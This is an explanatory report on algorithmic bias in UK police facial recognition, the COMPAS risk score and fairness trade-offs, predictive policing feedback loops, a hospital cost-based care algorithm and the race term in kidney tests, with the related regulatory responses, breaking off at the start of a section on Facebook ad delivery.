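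A false match puts someone in the database at risk, not the unknown person in the probe image. Most false candidates belong to the same group as the person in the probe, so the risk to each group depends on whose pictures the police submit. The laboratory estimated this effect by weighting its results to match the mix of people police arrest. Black and Asian people made up about 18% of those arrests, but they accounted for 56% of the top-ranked false candidates at a threshold of 0.7 and 37% with no threshold. These shares may be too high for the real database, because deliberate balancing raised the number of Black and Asian faces in the test database. A threshold increased the relative imbalance but reduced the number of false candidates in every group.

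### What part training data played

The laboratory tested the finished software but did not examine how Cognitec had trained it, so the published results are consistent with skewed training data having caused the gap but cannot establish it. In the work described in the previous section, NIST attributes uneven false positives largely to training data that lacks diversity. Poor photography is a weak alternative explanation, because Black women and Black men posed for the same kinds of pictures and had very different error rates.

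Another company's product shows that the gap was avoidable. The laboratory had earlier tested software from the Japanese firm NEC for two police forces, using similar methods and images. *Operational testing of facial recognition technology* reports no demographic variation in the NEC software's retrospective searches. But the two products could differ in design and in how they calculate scores, as well as in training data. Cognitec's software was also old. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the police version used an algorithm called B12, and the company completely replaced its technology for finding faces between that version and a later one, which used B16. Without access to the training data, outsiders cannot tell which of these differences explain the gap.

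### The threshold goes up, then down

Before the laboratory's test, the Home Office's own tests in 2022, a year after a software upgrade, had found more false positives for women than for men and differences between racial groups. The policing minister later told Parliament that the laboratory shared draft results with the Home Office in March 2024, that ministers first heard of the bias that October, and that the final report followed in April 2025 (Jones, 2026, *Police*).

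Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* revealed what police had done in the meantime, based on internal police documents. The investigation, for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, appeared the week after the Home Office published the test. Police chiefs had learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias, then reversed the order the following month after forces complained that the change left them with too few leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

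Those two percentages are hard to interpret. Even raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 lost only about 8% of correct matches on the volunteers' photographs, whereas the police lost three quarters of their results. Many of the lost results may have been false matches, in which case the higher threshold mostly worked as intended. Alternatively, blurred or badly angled probe images may give correct matches lower scores, and the police may have lost many real suspects. The council assumed the second explanation when it complained about "operational effectiveness", but counting possible matches cannot show which is right. That would require following a sample of searches to find out which candidates were the right people.

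The Home Office and the council refused to disclose the current threshold to Wilding and Boffey. However, the Home Office wrote in its summary that, at the setting police used, the software returned the correct match in "over 99%" of searches where one existed. In the laboratory's table, the rate was 97.4% at 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.80, which suggests that the police threshold was around 0.80 or lower. The differences between groups were large in that range, although the Home Office described them as arising "in a limited set of circumstances".

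The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, had not known either. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it "disappointing" that the Home Office and police bodies had not told the office despite regular contact. She asked the Home Office for urgent clarification.

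In March 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights pressed the government on the match threshold. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), its letter to the Home Secretary, asked whether police were still using the old algorithm and whether any rule would confine them to settings without significant bias. It also asked how many people police had arrested because of a mistaken face match. The police council's documents recorded no reports of wrongful arrests from searches of the national database as of November 2025. But the human rights organisation Liberty had since told the committee of alleged wrongful arrests of men from ethnic minorities after face recognition errors. One allegation concerned an Asian man arrested over a burglary 100 miles away.

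### Whether human checks are enough

Ministers and police have defended a lower threshold on the grounds that a missed match may let an offender escape, while two trained people can discard a false match. The laboratory could not assess this argument because its test excluded human review. The Home Office asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, the police inspectorate, to examine how forces used the searches and whether the bias had affected anyone.

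The inspectorate reported in November 2026 that the checks often fell short. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage, lists the main findings. Some investigators did not know that a result was intelligence, not evidence. Some made too few further enquiries, and in a few cases officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. Operators had also submitted pictures that were blurred or contained several faces. Forces had kept custody images that they should have deleted, which exposes people who should no longer be in the database to false matches.

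Police run so many searches that even occasional lapses matter. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells face comparison software, cites the inspectorate's figure of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. The figure under the stricter threshold had been 14%, though the two figures may not count searches in the same way. The post also reports that police did not always record their searches. Without a record, someone who became a suspect through a false match might be unable to find out why.

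Police chiefs accepted the need for safeguards but still argued for the technology. Ben Russell, who leads on face recognition for the police council, said forces were committed to using it ethically and proportionately, and welcomed the inspectorate's recognition of its "exciting possibilities". Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against surveillance, thought the findings meant a significantly higher risk of people being arrested for crimes in towns they had never visited. Pete Fussey, a professor who had advised the police on face recognition, pointed out that the law requires meaningful human scrutiny. He had earlier asked whether the searches were useful only if police accepted racial and gender bias.

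### A new algorithm and a new law

The Home Office is responding to the bias by replacing the software. The laboratory has tested an algorithm from the French company Idemia for a new national matching service. In December 2025 the Home Office expected to begin operational tests early in 2026. By November it said forces could roll out the new algorithm from 2027, and the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) called the algorithm "without bias".

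It had earlier claimed only that police could use the new algorithm at settings with no significant demographic variation. The old algorithm already came close to that. At a threshold of 0.85, the laboratory found no statistically significant differences in the old algorithm's false positive rates, even though the measured rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for white people. With only 60 Black women among the volunteers, the test could easily miss a real difference of that size. A better algorithm may let police find more suspects at a fair setting, but they would still have to use that setting.

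On 4 November 2026, the government also announced a new law on police use of face recognition. The law would require independent tests for bias by age, sex and race, and create a watchdog that could seek an injunction to stop a force that broke the rules from using the technology. A statutory code of practice would set standards for police, with a separate code for businesses. The announcement did not mention match thresholds. Because the Cognitec software could appear fair at a threshold of 0.85 and plainly unfair at 0.80, a test for bias would offer limited protection unless the code also fixed the thresholds that police may use.

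William Webster, the independent Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan but said it lacked detail. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asked which safeguards Parliament would write into the law itself, who would judge whether a particular use was acceptable and whether the watchdog would have enough resources. He expected a forthcoming Police Reform Bill to answer these questions.

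On 20 November, after London's Metropolitan Police announced that 100 officers were trying out handheld face scans in the street, Big Brother Watch demanded that police stop new deployments until Parliament has legislated. Big Brother Watch (2026) said that Black and Asian people accounted for almost a quarter of such scans in South Wales, where they make up 7% of the population. Fairer software would not change whom officers choose to scan.

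## The COMPAS risk score and the dispute over what fairness means

American courts use risk scores to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again or to miss a court date, and judges may consult them when deciding whom to keep in jail before trial. The right answer is less certain for these scores than for face recognition, where two photographs either show the same person or don't. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS, one of the most widely used scores, wrongly rated Black defendants as risky about twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that a given score meant about the same risk in both groups. Both claims were correct, and researchers soon proved that an imperfect score cannot be fair in both senses when the groups' arrest rates differ.

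### The audit in Broward County

COMPAS rates each defendant's risk from 1 to 10, with scores up to 4 counted as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, Northpointe derived its scores from 137 questions, which defendants answered or officials filled in from criminal records. The company told the reporters that its formula included education and employment, but it kept the calculation secret. ProPublica therefore compared the scores with what happened to the defendants afterwards.

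A companion article, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, explains the method. The reporters chose Broward County in Florida because it used COMPAS for pretrial decisions and the state has strong open-records laws. They obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014, kept the 11,757 assessed before trial, and matched them to court and jail records by name and date of birth. A new arrest within two years counted as reoffending, since Northpointe's own guide defined the prediction that way. A medium or high score counted as a prediction that the person would reoffend. These were the results for the Black and white defendants with enough follow-up:

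| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| No new arrest, but medium or high score (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| New arrest, but low score (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Share of people with medium or high scores who had a new arrest | 63% | 59% |

The gap remained when ProPublica counted only high scores as predictions of reoffending, with false positive rates of 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. Black defendants were also 45% more likely to get a medium or high score than white defendants of the same age, sex, criminal history and reoffending outcome. A separate COMPAS score for violent crime was far less reliable. Only 20% of the people it flagged were arrested for a new violent crime within two years, and its false positive rates were 38% for Black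 defendants and 18% for white defendants.

Among people it could not follow for two years, ProPublica mistakenly kept those who had already reoffended and dropped the rest. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) calculated that this raised the overall reoffending rate in the data from 36.2% to 45.1%. It also distorted the last row of the table, but it had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

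### Why both sides could be right

Northpointe based its defence on that last row. About six in ten of the people COMPAS flagged had a new arrest, whatever their race. This equality between groups is called predictive parity. Other researchers defended COMPAS on the related ground of calibration, meaning that people with the same score are equally likely to reoffend whichever group they belong to. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) confirmed that COMPAS was approximately calibrated by race and had predictive parity at the cut-offs in dispute.

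Calibration matters because if a score of 7 meant a much higher risk for one group than for another, a judge would have a reason to read the same score differently depending on the defendant's group. COMPAS was poorly calibrated by sex. In ProPublica's data, 61.2% of men with high scores reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women with high scores. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

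Chouldechova showed that predictive parity itself forces the error rates apart when base rates differ. The quantities obey an identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, p is the base rate, and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flagged people who reoffend. The identity can be illustrated with two groups of 1,000 people and a score that has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in both. In the first group the base rate is 0.5, so 500 people will reoffend and the score flags 325 of them. Those 325 make up 60% of everyone it flags, so it must also flag about 217 of the 500 people who will not reoffend, a false positive rate of 43%. In the second group the base rate is 0.4. The score flags 260 of the 400 future reoffenders and about 173 of the other 600 people, a false positive rate of 29%.

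In this example, the people flagged by the score are equally likely to reoffend in both groups (equal PPV), and the score misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But people who do not reoffend are still about one and a half times as likely to be flagged if they belong to the first group. Chouldechova calculated that lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants in Broward County to the white level, while keeping the PPV equal, would mean missing about 70% of Black reoffenders. She thought it might sometimes be better to let the PPV differ, for example by setting a separate cut-off for each group, but a court that did so would be treating defendants differently because of their race.

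In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores without a cut-off. They considered three conditions: the scores are calibrated within each group, the average score is the same in both groups among people who will reoffend, and it is also the same in both groups among people who will not. Northpointe's defenders had relied on the first condition, while ProPublica's complaint concerned the other two. A score can meet all three only if both groups reoffend at the same rate or the score predicts perfectly.

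The result follows from simple algebra. Suppose future reoffenders have an average score of y in both groups and everyone else has an average score of x. If the scores are calibrated, each group's average score equals its base rate p, so p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, which rearranges to x = p × (1 − y + x). Two different values of p can satisfy this equation only if x is 0 and y is 1, which requires perfect prediction. The result applies to any method of assigning scores, including human judgement. A score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

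A more accurate score would narrow the gap, so these proofs alone do not justify a large one. If the score in the example had a PPV of 0.9 and an FNR of 0.1, the false positive rates would be 10% and about 7%, instead of 43% and 29%. COMPAS was much less accurate than that. It ranked two random defendants correctly about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The proofs also leave open which kind of fairness a court should give up. That depends on how the court uses the score. If a high score brings extra support, a false positive may even benefit the defendant. If it brings jail or a longer sentence, a larger share of the people who would not reoffend will be punished in the group with the higher base rate.

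### Arrests are not crimes

ProPublica and Northpointe both measured reoffending by arrests, although a risk score is supposed to predict crime. American police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so many people in the Broward data who were not arrested again may still have reoffended. Chouldechova warned that fairness tests based on arrest records may mislead if police catch offenders from one group more often than those from another.

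Suppose half the people in each of two groups reoffend, but police arrest 80% of the reoffenders in one group and 60% in the other. Arrest records will show base rates of 40% and 30%. A score that reproduces those records will pass a test for calibration, and its developer can attribute the unequal false positive rates to the difference in base rates, although the groups reoffend at the same rate. This is label bias, which also affected a hospital algorithm that used the cost of care as a measure of illness. Nobody knows how much of the difference in Broward County arose this way. The bias is probably larger for offences such as drug possession, which police mostly find through searches, than for murder.

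Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016) studied predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will happen so that police can patrol there. It compared drug arrests in Oakland, California, with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on a national health survey and a simulated population matching the city's. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two areas whose residents were mostly poor and not white had about 200 times as many drug arrests as places outside them.

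Lum and Isaac then gave the police records to an algorithm published by PredPol, a leading vendor. The algorithm uses only the type, place and time of past crimes. For each day of 2011, it picked out the places where it predicted the most crime, to receive extra patrols. Black residents would have been subject to these patrols at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at roughly the same rate.

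In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and they added those discoveries to the data for the following days. This raised the forecast for the places police had just visited, so the algorithm sent police back and they found more crime there. Its forecasts increasingly placed most crime in the areas it already targeted, although the underlying crime had not changed.

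PredPol objected that it did not forecast drug crime because officers can enforce drug laws selectively, as Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* reported. Lum answered in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that she and Isaac had chosen drugs because health surveys provided an independent measure of the offence. She added that crimes reported by the public are also an uneven record, since some neighbourhoods report more than others. This is a fair answer about how bias can enter crime records, but the Oakland figures do not measure how skewed the records of burglary or car theft are.

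Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explained the loop with a simple model. One police officer covers two areas, and an urn contains balls of two colours, one colour for each area. Every morning the officer draws a ball, goes to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, a new ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The mix of balls represents the system's estimate of where crime happens.

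If both areas have the same crime rate, the mix of balls in the urn settles at a random value, not reliably at half and half. The odds of each value depend entirely on the balls in the urn at the start, so an early imbalance in the records can last forever. If the crime rates are 10% and 11%, the officer will eventually spend practically all the time in the second area, although a sensible split would be about 48% to 52%. This happens because the officer finds slightly more crime per visit there, each discovery makes another visit more likely, and the system gets no new data from the area the officer has stopped visiting.

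Crimes reported by residents weaken the loop because they enter the data regardless of where the officer is. With the same crime rates, the officer goes to the second area 62% of the time if reports carry a tenth of the weight in the data and 54% if they carry half, according to the formula Ensign and colleagues derived. This supports PredPol's preference for crimes that victims report, provided the reports are accurate. Ensign and colleagues also showed that a police force can break the loop by filtering officers' discoveries to offset how often they visit each area.

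There is less evidence from real patrols. PredPol's founders reported that in Los Angeles, people of colour made up about the same share of those arrested whether the software or human analysts had chosen the locations. The Markup (2021) later examined PredPol's predictions and found that they disproportionately targeted Black, Latino and low-income neighbourhoods. Both findings can be true, since human analysts work from much the same records.

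### Comparing algorithms with judges

A court that abandons risk scores goes back to relying on judges alone, and judges may do worse. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm on bail cases from New York City. Comparing it with judges was difficult because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The researchers relied on the fact that some judges release many more people than others, even though they receive similar cases. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, let the algorithm choose which of those defendants to jail, and compared the results with those of stricter judges.

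In their simulation, the algorithm could cut pretrial failures, which in New York mainly meant missed court dates, by about a quarter without jailing more people, or it could cut the number of people in jail by about 42% without increasing failures. It could make such gains while also reducing the proportion of Black and Hispanic people in jail. Judges did worse largely because they treated irrelevant details of a case as informative.

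Biased policing is less likely to distort these results than the Broward figures, because a court can record a missed appearance by anyone it has released, without police having to discover it. But the results come from a simulation in which the algorithm's choices take effect, and real judges can ignore a score. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a risk score used in Kentucky in early 2011, which rated defendants as low or moderate risk in 90% of cases. Judges released people without money bail in only 32% of those cases. That June, the state passed a law recommending release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. The economist Alex Albright found that lenient decisions then rose by 50% for defendants just below the high-risk cut-off and did not change for those just above it. The score had not changed, so the recommendation must have caused the rise, perhaps because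 judges could now share the blame if a released defendant committed a crime.

Algorithms may also be easier to inspect than people, as Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argued in their work on discrimination. Kentucky's score, for example, used twelve questions with published points. A defendant received seven points for a new charge while another case was pending, two for lacking a verified local address of at least a year, and one for lacking a verified means of support. Anyone can see that poverty counted against a defendant and argue about whether it should. COMPAS could not be inspected this way because Northpointe kept its calculation secret, so this advantage depends on what developers disclose.

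### The campaign in Los Angeles

In August 2016, within months of the COMPAS audit, 17 organisations, including the ACLU and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, issued a statement condemning predictive policing products as biased and secretive (Common Dreams, 2016).

The Los Angeles Police Department had been one of PredPol's first customers. It also ran Operation LASER, which sent officers to places with gun and gang violence and listed at least 12 "chronic offenders" in each participating area. Analysts did much of this work by hand, but their points system could create a feedback loop too. As first designed, it gave people five points each for gang membership, being on parole or probation, a past arrest with a handgun and a violent crime on their record. Each recent "quality police contact" added another point, so a person whom officers stopped more often could rise up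 the list, which invited more stops. (The department said it counted only contacts involving a gun.)

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a local campaign group, sued for records of the programme and challenged it before the civilian Police Commission, which ordered a review in August 2018. Its inspector general's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) found that police selected chronic offenders inconsistently across the city. It also found that most people on the lists had few or no recorded contacts with police, and that officers usually spent little time in the locations marked by LASER and PredPol. The feedback loop may therefore have been weaker in practice than in the simulations. The inspector general could not establish whether either programme reduced crime.

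The department ended LASER in April 2019. The Los Angeles Times' *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (2019) quoted the department's spokesman as saying the data was "inconsistent". Opponents then concentrated on PredPol. Graduate students at the University of California, Los Angeles, had urged the commission to reject research the department used to justify the software, because the researcher had helped create it, Courthouse News reported. In October the coalition organised a letter from 450 academics. The department dropped PredPol in April 2020. Its chief cited pandemic budget cuts and denied that activists' concerns had played a part, but Hamid Khan of the coalition told BuzzFeed News that the decision clearly resulted from the coalition's organising. The audits had also given the department little evidence that the software was worth paying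 for.

### Pretrial scores after 2018

Civil rights groups found it harder to oppose risk scores in court because many reformers saw the scores as a way to end money bail, which keeps people in jail when they cannot pay. The Pretrial Justice Institute, a Baltimore non-profit, had helped the tools spread to most states, according to Simonite (2020), in *Algorithms Were Supposed to Fix the Bail System. They Haven't*. In 2017 several associations of defence lawyers endorsed validated scores.

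More than 100 organisations rejected this approach in 2018. The Leadership Conference's *More than 100 Civil Rights, Digital Justice, and Community-Based Organizations Raise Concerns* explained that they wanted to end money bail without replacing it with an algorithm. Where courts kept using the scores, the groups demanded transparency and accountability to the communities affected. David Robinson of Upturn, a group that studies technology and justice, asked which risk the tools measured, since missing a court date is different from fleeing or hurting someone. The Brooklyn Community Bail Fund reported that New York City's tool had rated 88% of its clients as moderate or high flight risks and not recommended their release, yet 95% had attended every court date. These figures suggest that the tool overestimated the risk, though the fund may have helped its clients get to court or chosen clients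 who were likely to attend.

In the Berkman Klein Center's *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns* (2019), 27 researchers wrote that no available tool could adequately distinguish one person's risk of violence from another's. The Pretrial Justice Institute withdrew its support for such tools in February 2020. Its *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* declared that they "can no longer be a part of our solution" because they relied on data reflecting structural racism. Its practical objection was that some places that adopted the tools had released many more people but many others had not, and racial disparities had persisted in both.

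*The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, 2022) responded to the institute by defending the tools against charges of inaccuracy, racial bias and increased detention. *Pretrial Assessments* (2024), from the National Association of Pretrial Services Agencies, reported that most of the studies it reviewed found no bias. Such studies often test whether a score predicts new arrests equally well for each group, which is close to the standard Northpointe used. They therefore give little reason for critics to change their minds if they object to unequal false positives or to arrests as a measure of crime.

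American courts continued to use the scores after the campaign. In January 2025, McKay reported that many states still used algorithms to estimate defendants' risk before trial.

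## A hospital algorithm that used medical cost as a measure of need

Hospitals record both what their patients cost and how ill they are, whereas courts have only arrests to show who reoffended. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) used both kinds of record to audit software that scored patients to select some for extra care. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The developer had trained the algorithm to predict spending, and the American health care system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients.

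### What the algorithm was for

High-risk care management programmes give people with complex health needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. This help is expensive, so hospitals and insurers use software to choose who gets it. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year. The study did not name the software it examined, but New York officials identified it as Impact Pro, from UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum.

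The researchers obtained the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Each year the algorithm predicted a patient's total medical costs from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medications, costs, age and sex, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients with the top 3% of scores for the programme. It referred everyone else above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

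Cost was a reasonable label. Sicker patients generally cost more, insurers already record every payment, and the programme was partly meant to save money. The Society of Actuaries had judged the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind by how well they predicted cost. Obermeyer and colleagues objected that these programmes do not reduce spending overall. The programmes mainly prevent sudden crises that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home.

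### From equal illness to unequal scores

Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than care for white patients. The gap was still $1,144 when the researchers compared people with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, but they had higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the difference. The researchers suggested that poverty makes it harder to travel to a clinic or take time off work, and that Black patients may trust doctors less or receive worse treatment from them. They cited a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to Black doctors accepted more preventive care than those assigned to white doctors.

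The algorithm predicted these unequal costs accurately. Among patients with the median score, Black patients went on to have medical costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same costs. At the cut-off for automatic identification, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. The researchers calculated that the difference in blood sugar alone corresponded to a 30% difference in the risk of death.

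To estimate how many people this affected, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it, until the next patients to be swapped were equally ill. The Black share of those above the cut-off rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure is more useful for measuring the gap than for predicting who would get help under a fair algorithm, because the simulation did not also bring in sicker white patients from below the cut-off, and it relied on patients' actual illnesses, information no algorithm has in advance.

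### Why ordinary checks would have missed it

Leaving out race did not help because the bias was in the label, medical cost. A model that predicted every patient's costs perfectly, from any set of inputs, would still have underestimated the needs of Black patients. Adding race would probably have changed little, since Black and white patients with the same score already cost about the same.

Developers normally check a model's predictions against the outcome it was trained to predict. This algorithm would have passed that check because its scores were well calibrated for cost in both groups. COMPAS passed a similar test with rearrest as the outcome.

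A comparison of selection rates would have been even more misleading. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the cut-off, so the algorithm selected them at a higher rate than white patients. Under the four-fifths rule, it would have appeared to discriminate against white patients. An auditor can see the disparity only by accounting for how ill patients are, which requires health records as well as scores.

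### Changing the label

The researchers used the same method to train three new models on the hospital's data. They left out race and gave each model a different label. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores under each model.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients |
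|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. The model became worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones. It remained almost as good at finding patients with avoidable costs, so a hospital that mainly wanted to prevent emergencies would have lost little by switching.

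Chronic conditions are an imperfect measure of need too, because a group that doctors under-diagnose will look healthier than it is. The study also assumed, as the hospitals did, that the sickest patients benefit most from the programme.

Doctors made the final decision for most candidates, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and the difference is small enough to be chance. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2%.

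After their analysis, the researchers contacted the developer, which repeated it on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the developer then replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost, keeping the inputs and training process the same. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The test used stored data, and the developer had not yet put a new version into use when the study appeared, so the 84% does not measure a change in patients' care.

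Later researchers have tried to make such problems easier to detect before anyone builds a full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) describes AEquity, a method based on how readily a model can learn from each group's examples. In one test, its developers applied it to the cost case using 1,024 records, half from each race and about 3% of the data available to them. From this sample, AEquity could identify which of the same three labels would produce the least bias. A hospital could run this check with little data, but only on outcomes it already records.

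### The regulators' response

On 25 October 2019, the date of the journal issue that carried the study, New York's financial services superintendent and health commissioner wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive. Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* reports that they told the company to show that Impact Pro was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. They made the same demand about any other data analytics program the company used. FOX 5 New York's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* quotes their view that such results, "whether intentional or not", were unlawful in the state. This was in effect a claim of disparate impact, which suited the facts because nobody had accused Optum of intending to disadvantage Black patients.

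Other officials then looked beyond one company. In December 2019 Senators Cory Booker and Ron Wyden asked federal agencies and five large insurers what they were doing about biased health algorithms. In 2020 Congress requested a federal review of race- and ethnicity-based algorithms in health care, as *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* recounts. In 2022 California's attorney general asked 30 hospital chief executives which decision tools they used and how they checked them for racial bias.

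### The race term in kidney tests

Doctors and medical students were already campaigning against a different kind of bias, visible in a published formula. Laboratories use a person's age, sex and blood level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well their kidneys filter blood. A widely used formula from 2009 raised this estimate by about 16% if the patient was Black. Its developers included the adjustment because Black participants in their research had higher creatinine on average than others with the same measured kidney function. They estimated the size of the adjustment from data, but they explicitly chose to include race.

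The adjustment made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than those of otherwise similar white patients, which could delay a transplant. In the United States, adults can start building up waiting time for a kidney once their estimated kidney function falls to 20 or below, even if they are not on dialysis. A blood test result that gave a white patient an estimate of 18 would give a Black patient of the same age and sex about 21, so only the white patient would qualify.

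Students and doctors pressed individual hospitals to drop the race adjustment. Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston did so in 2017, and the University of Washington's hospitals followed in 2020. Some kidney specialists worried that simply removing the adjustment would make Black patients' kidneys look worse than they were. Doctors might then withhold drugs or underdose patients, and hospitals might turn away healthy Black donors. In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology, whose members included patients, recommended a new formula that researchers had refitted to the data without race.

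The national transplant network barred race-based estimates in 2022. From January 2023 it also required hospitals to find Black patients on the waiting list whom the old formula had delayed and to credit them with the lost time. By March 2024 more than 14,000 people had received credit, averaging about two years. The policy did not increase the supply of kidneys, so moving these patients up the list meant that others would wait longer.

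Removing race was therefore part of the remedy for the kidney formula, although it had not helped with the cost algorithm. The kidney campaigners could also prove their case more easily, because they could work out the formula's effect on any patient with a calculator. Similar changes have followed elsewhere in medicine. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* reports that considering race when interpreting lung function tests had led doctors to miss lung disease in Black patients, and that an American Thoracic Society panel decided in 2023 that doctors should no longer do so.

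### The federal rule on decision tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule under Section 1557 that covers "patient care decision support tools". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *ACA Section 1557 Final Regulations* (2024), the rule binds any organisation that receives HHS funding directly or indirectly, including providers paid through Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. These organisations had until 1 May 2025 to comply with the part on decision tools.

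That part forbids these organisations from discriminating through such tools on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. They must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of these traits, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* explains that the rule covers paper flowcharts as well as software, but only tools that support clinical decisions affecting patients. The National Health Law Program's *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms* called the rule "a strong step" but noted that it does not cover many other tools used in health care.

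The duty to search for risky tools fits the old kidney formula much better than the cost algorithm. The formula used race as an input, so a hospital would have to identify it. The cost algorithm did not use race, and the duty would cover it only because it used age and sex. A hospital would have no duty to look for a similar tool that used none of the listed traits, however biased its label, although the general ban on discrimination would still apply.

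The rule remains in force in late 2026, but its effect on race discrimination is uncertain. In October 2025 a federal court struck down the wider regulation's provisions on gender identity. In June 2026 HHS said it would continue to enforce the protections on race, age and disability. But the next month HHS ended disparate-impact liability under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans race discrimination in federally funded programmes. The department will still consider statistical disparities, but only as evidence of intentional discrimination.

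LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* notes that the July change applies only to Title VI, so it did not repeal the rule on decision tools. But Section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI, and HHS could now read that ban as covering only intentional discrimination. If it does, it could do little about an algorithm like Optum's, whose developer excluded race and chose a label that the whole industry used.

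## Facebook's delivery of housing and job advertisements

Facebook's advertising system, like Optum's algorithm, predicts a convenient label, in this case whether a user will click on an advertisement. It learns from records of past clicks and favours the users it expects to respond. If men have clicked more often on pictures of lorries, an employer advertising for drivers may reach mostly men, even after asking Facebook to include everyone. People who never see the advertisement are unlikely to apply, so they can miss out on the job before the employer or its hiring software has assessed anyone.

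### Targeting and delivery

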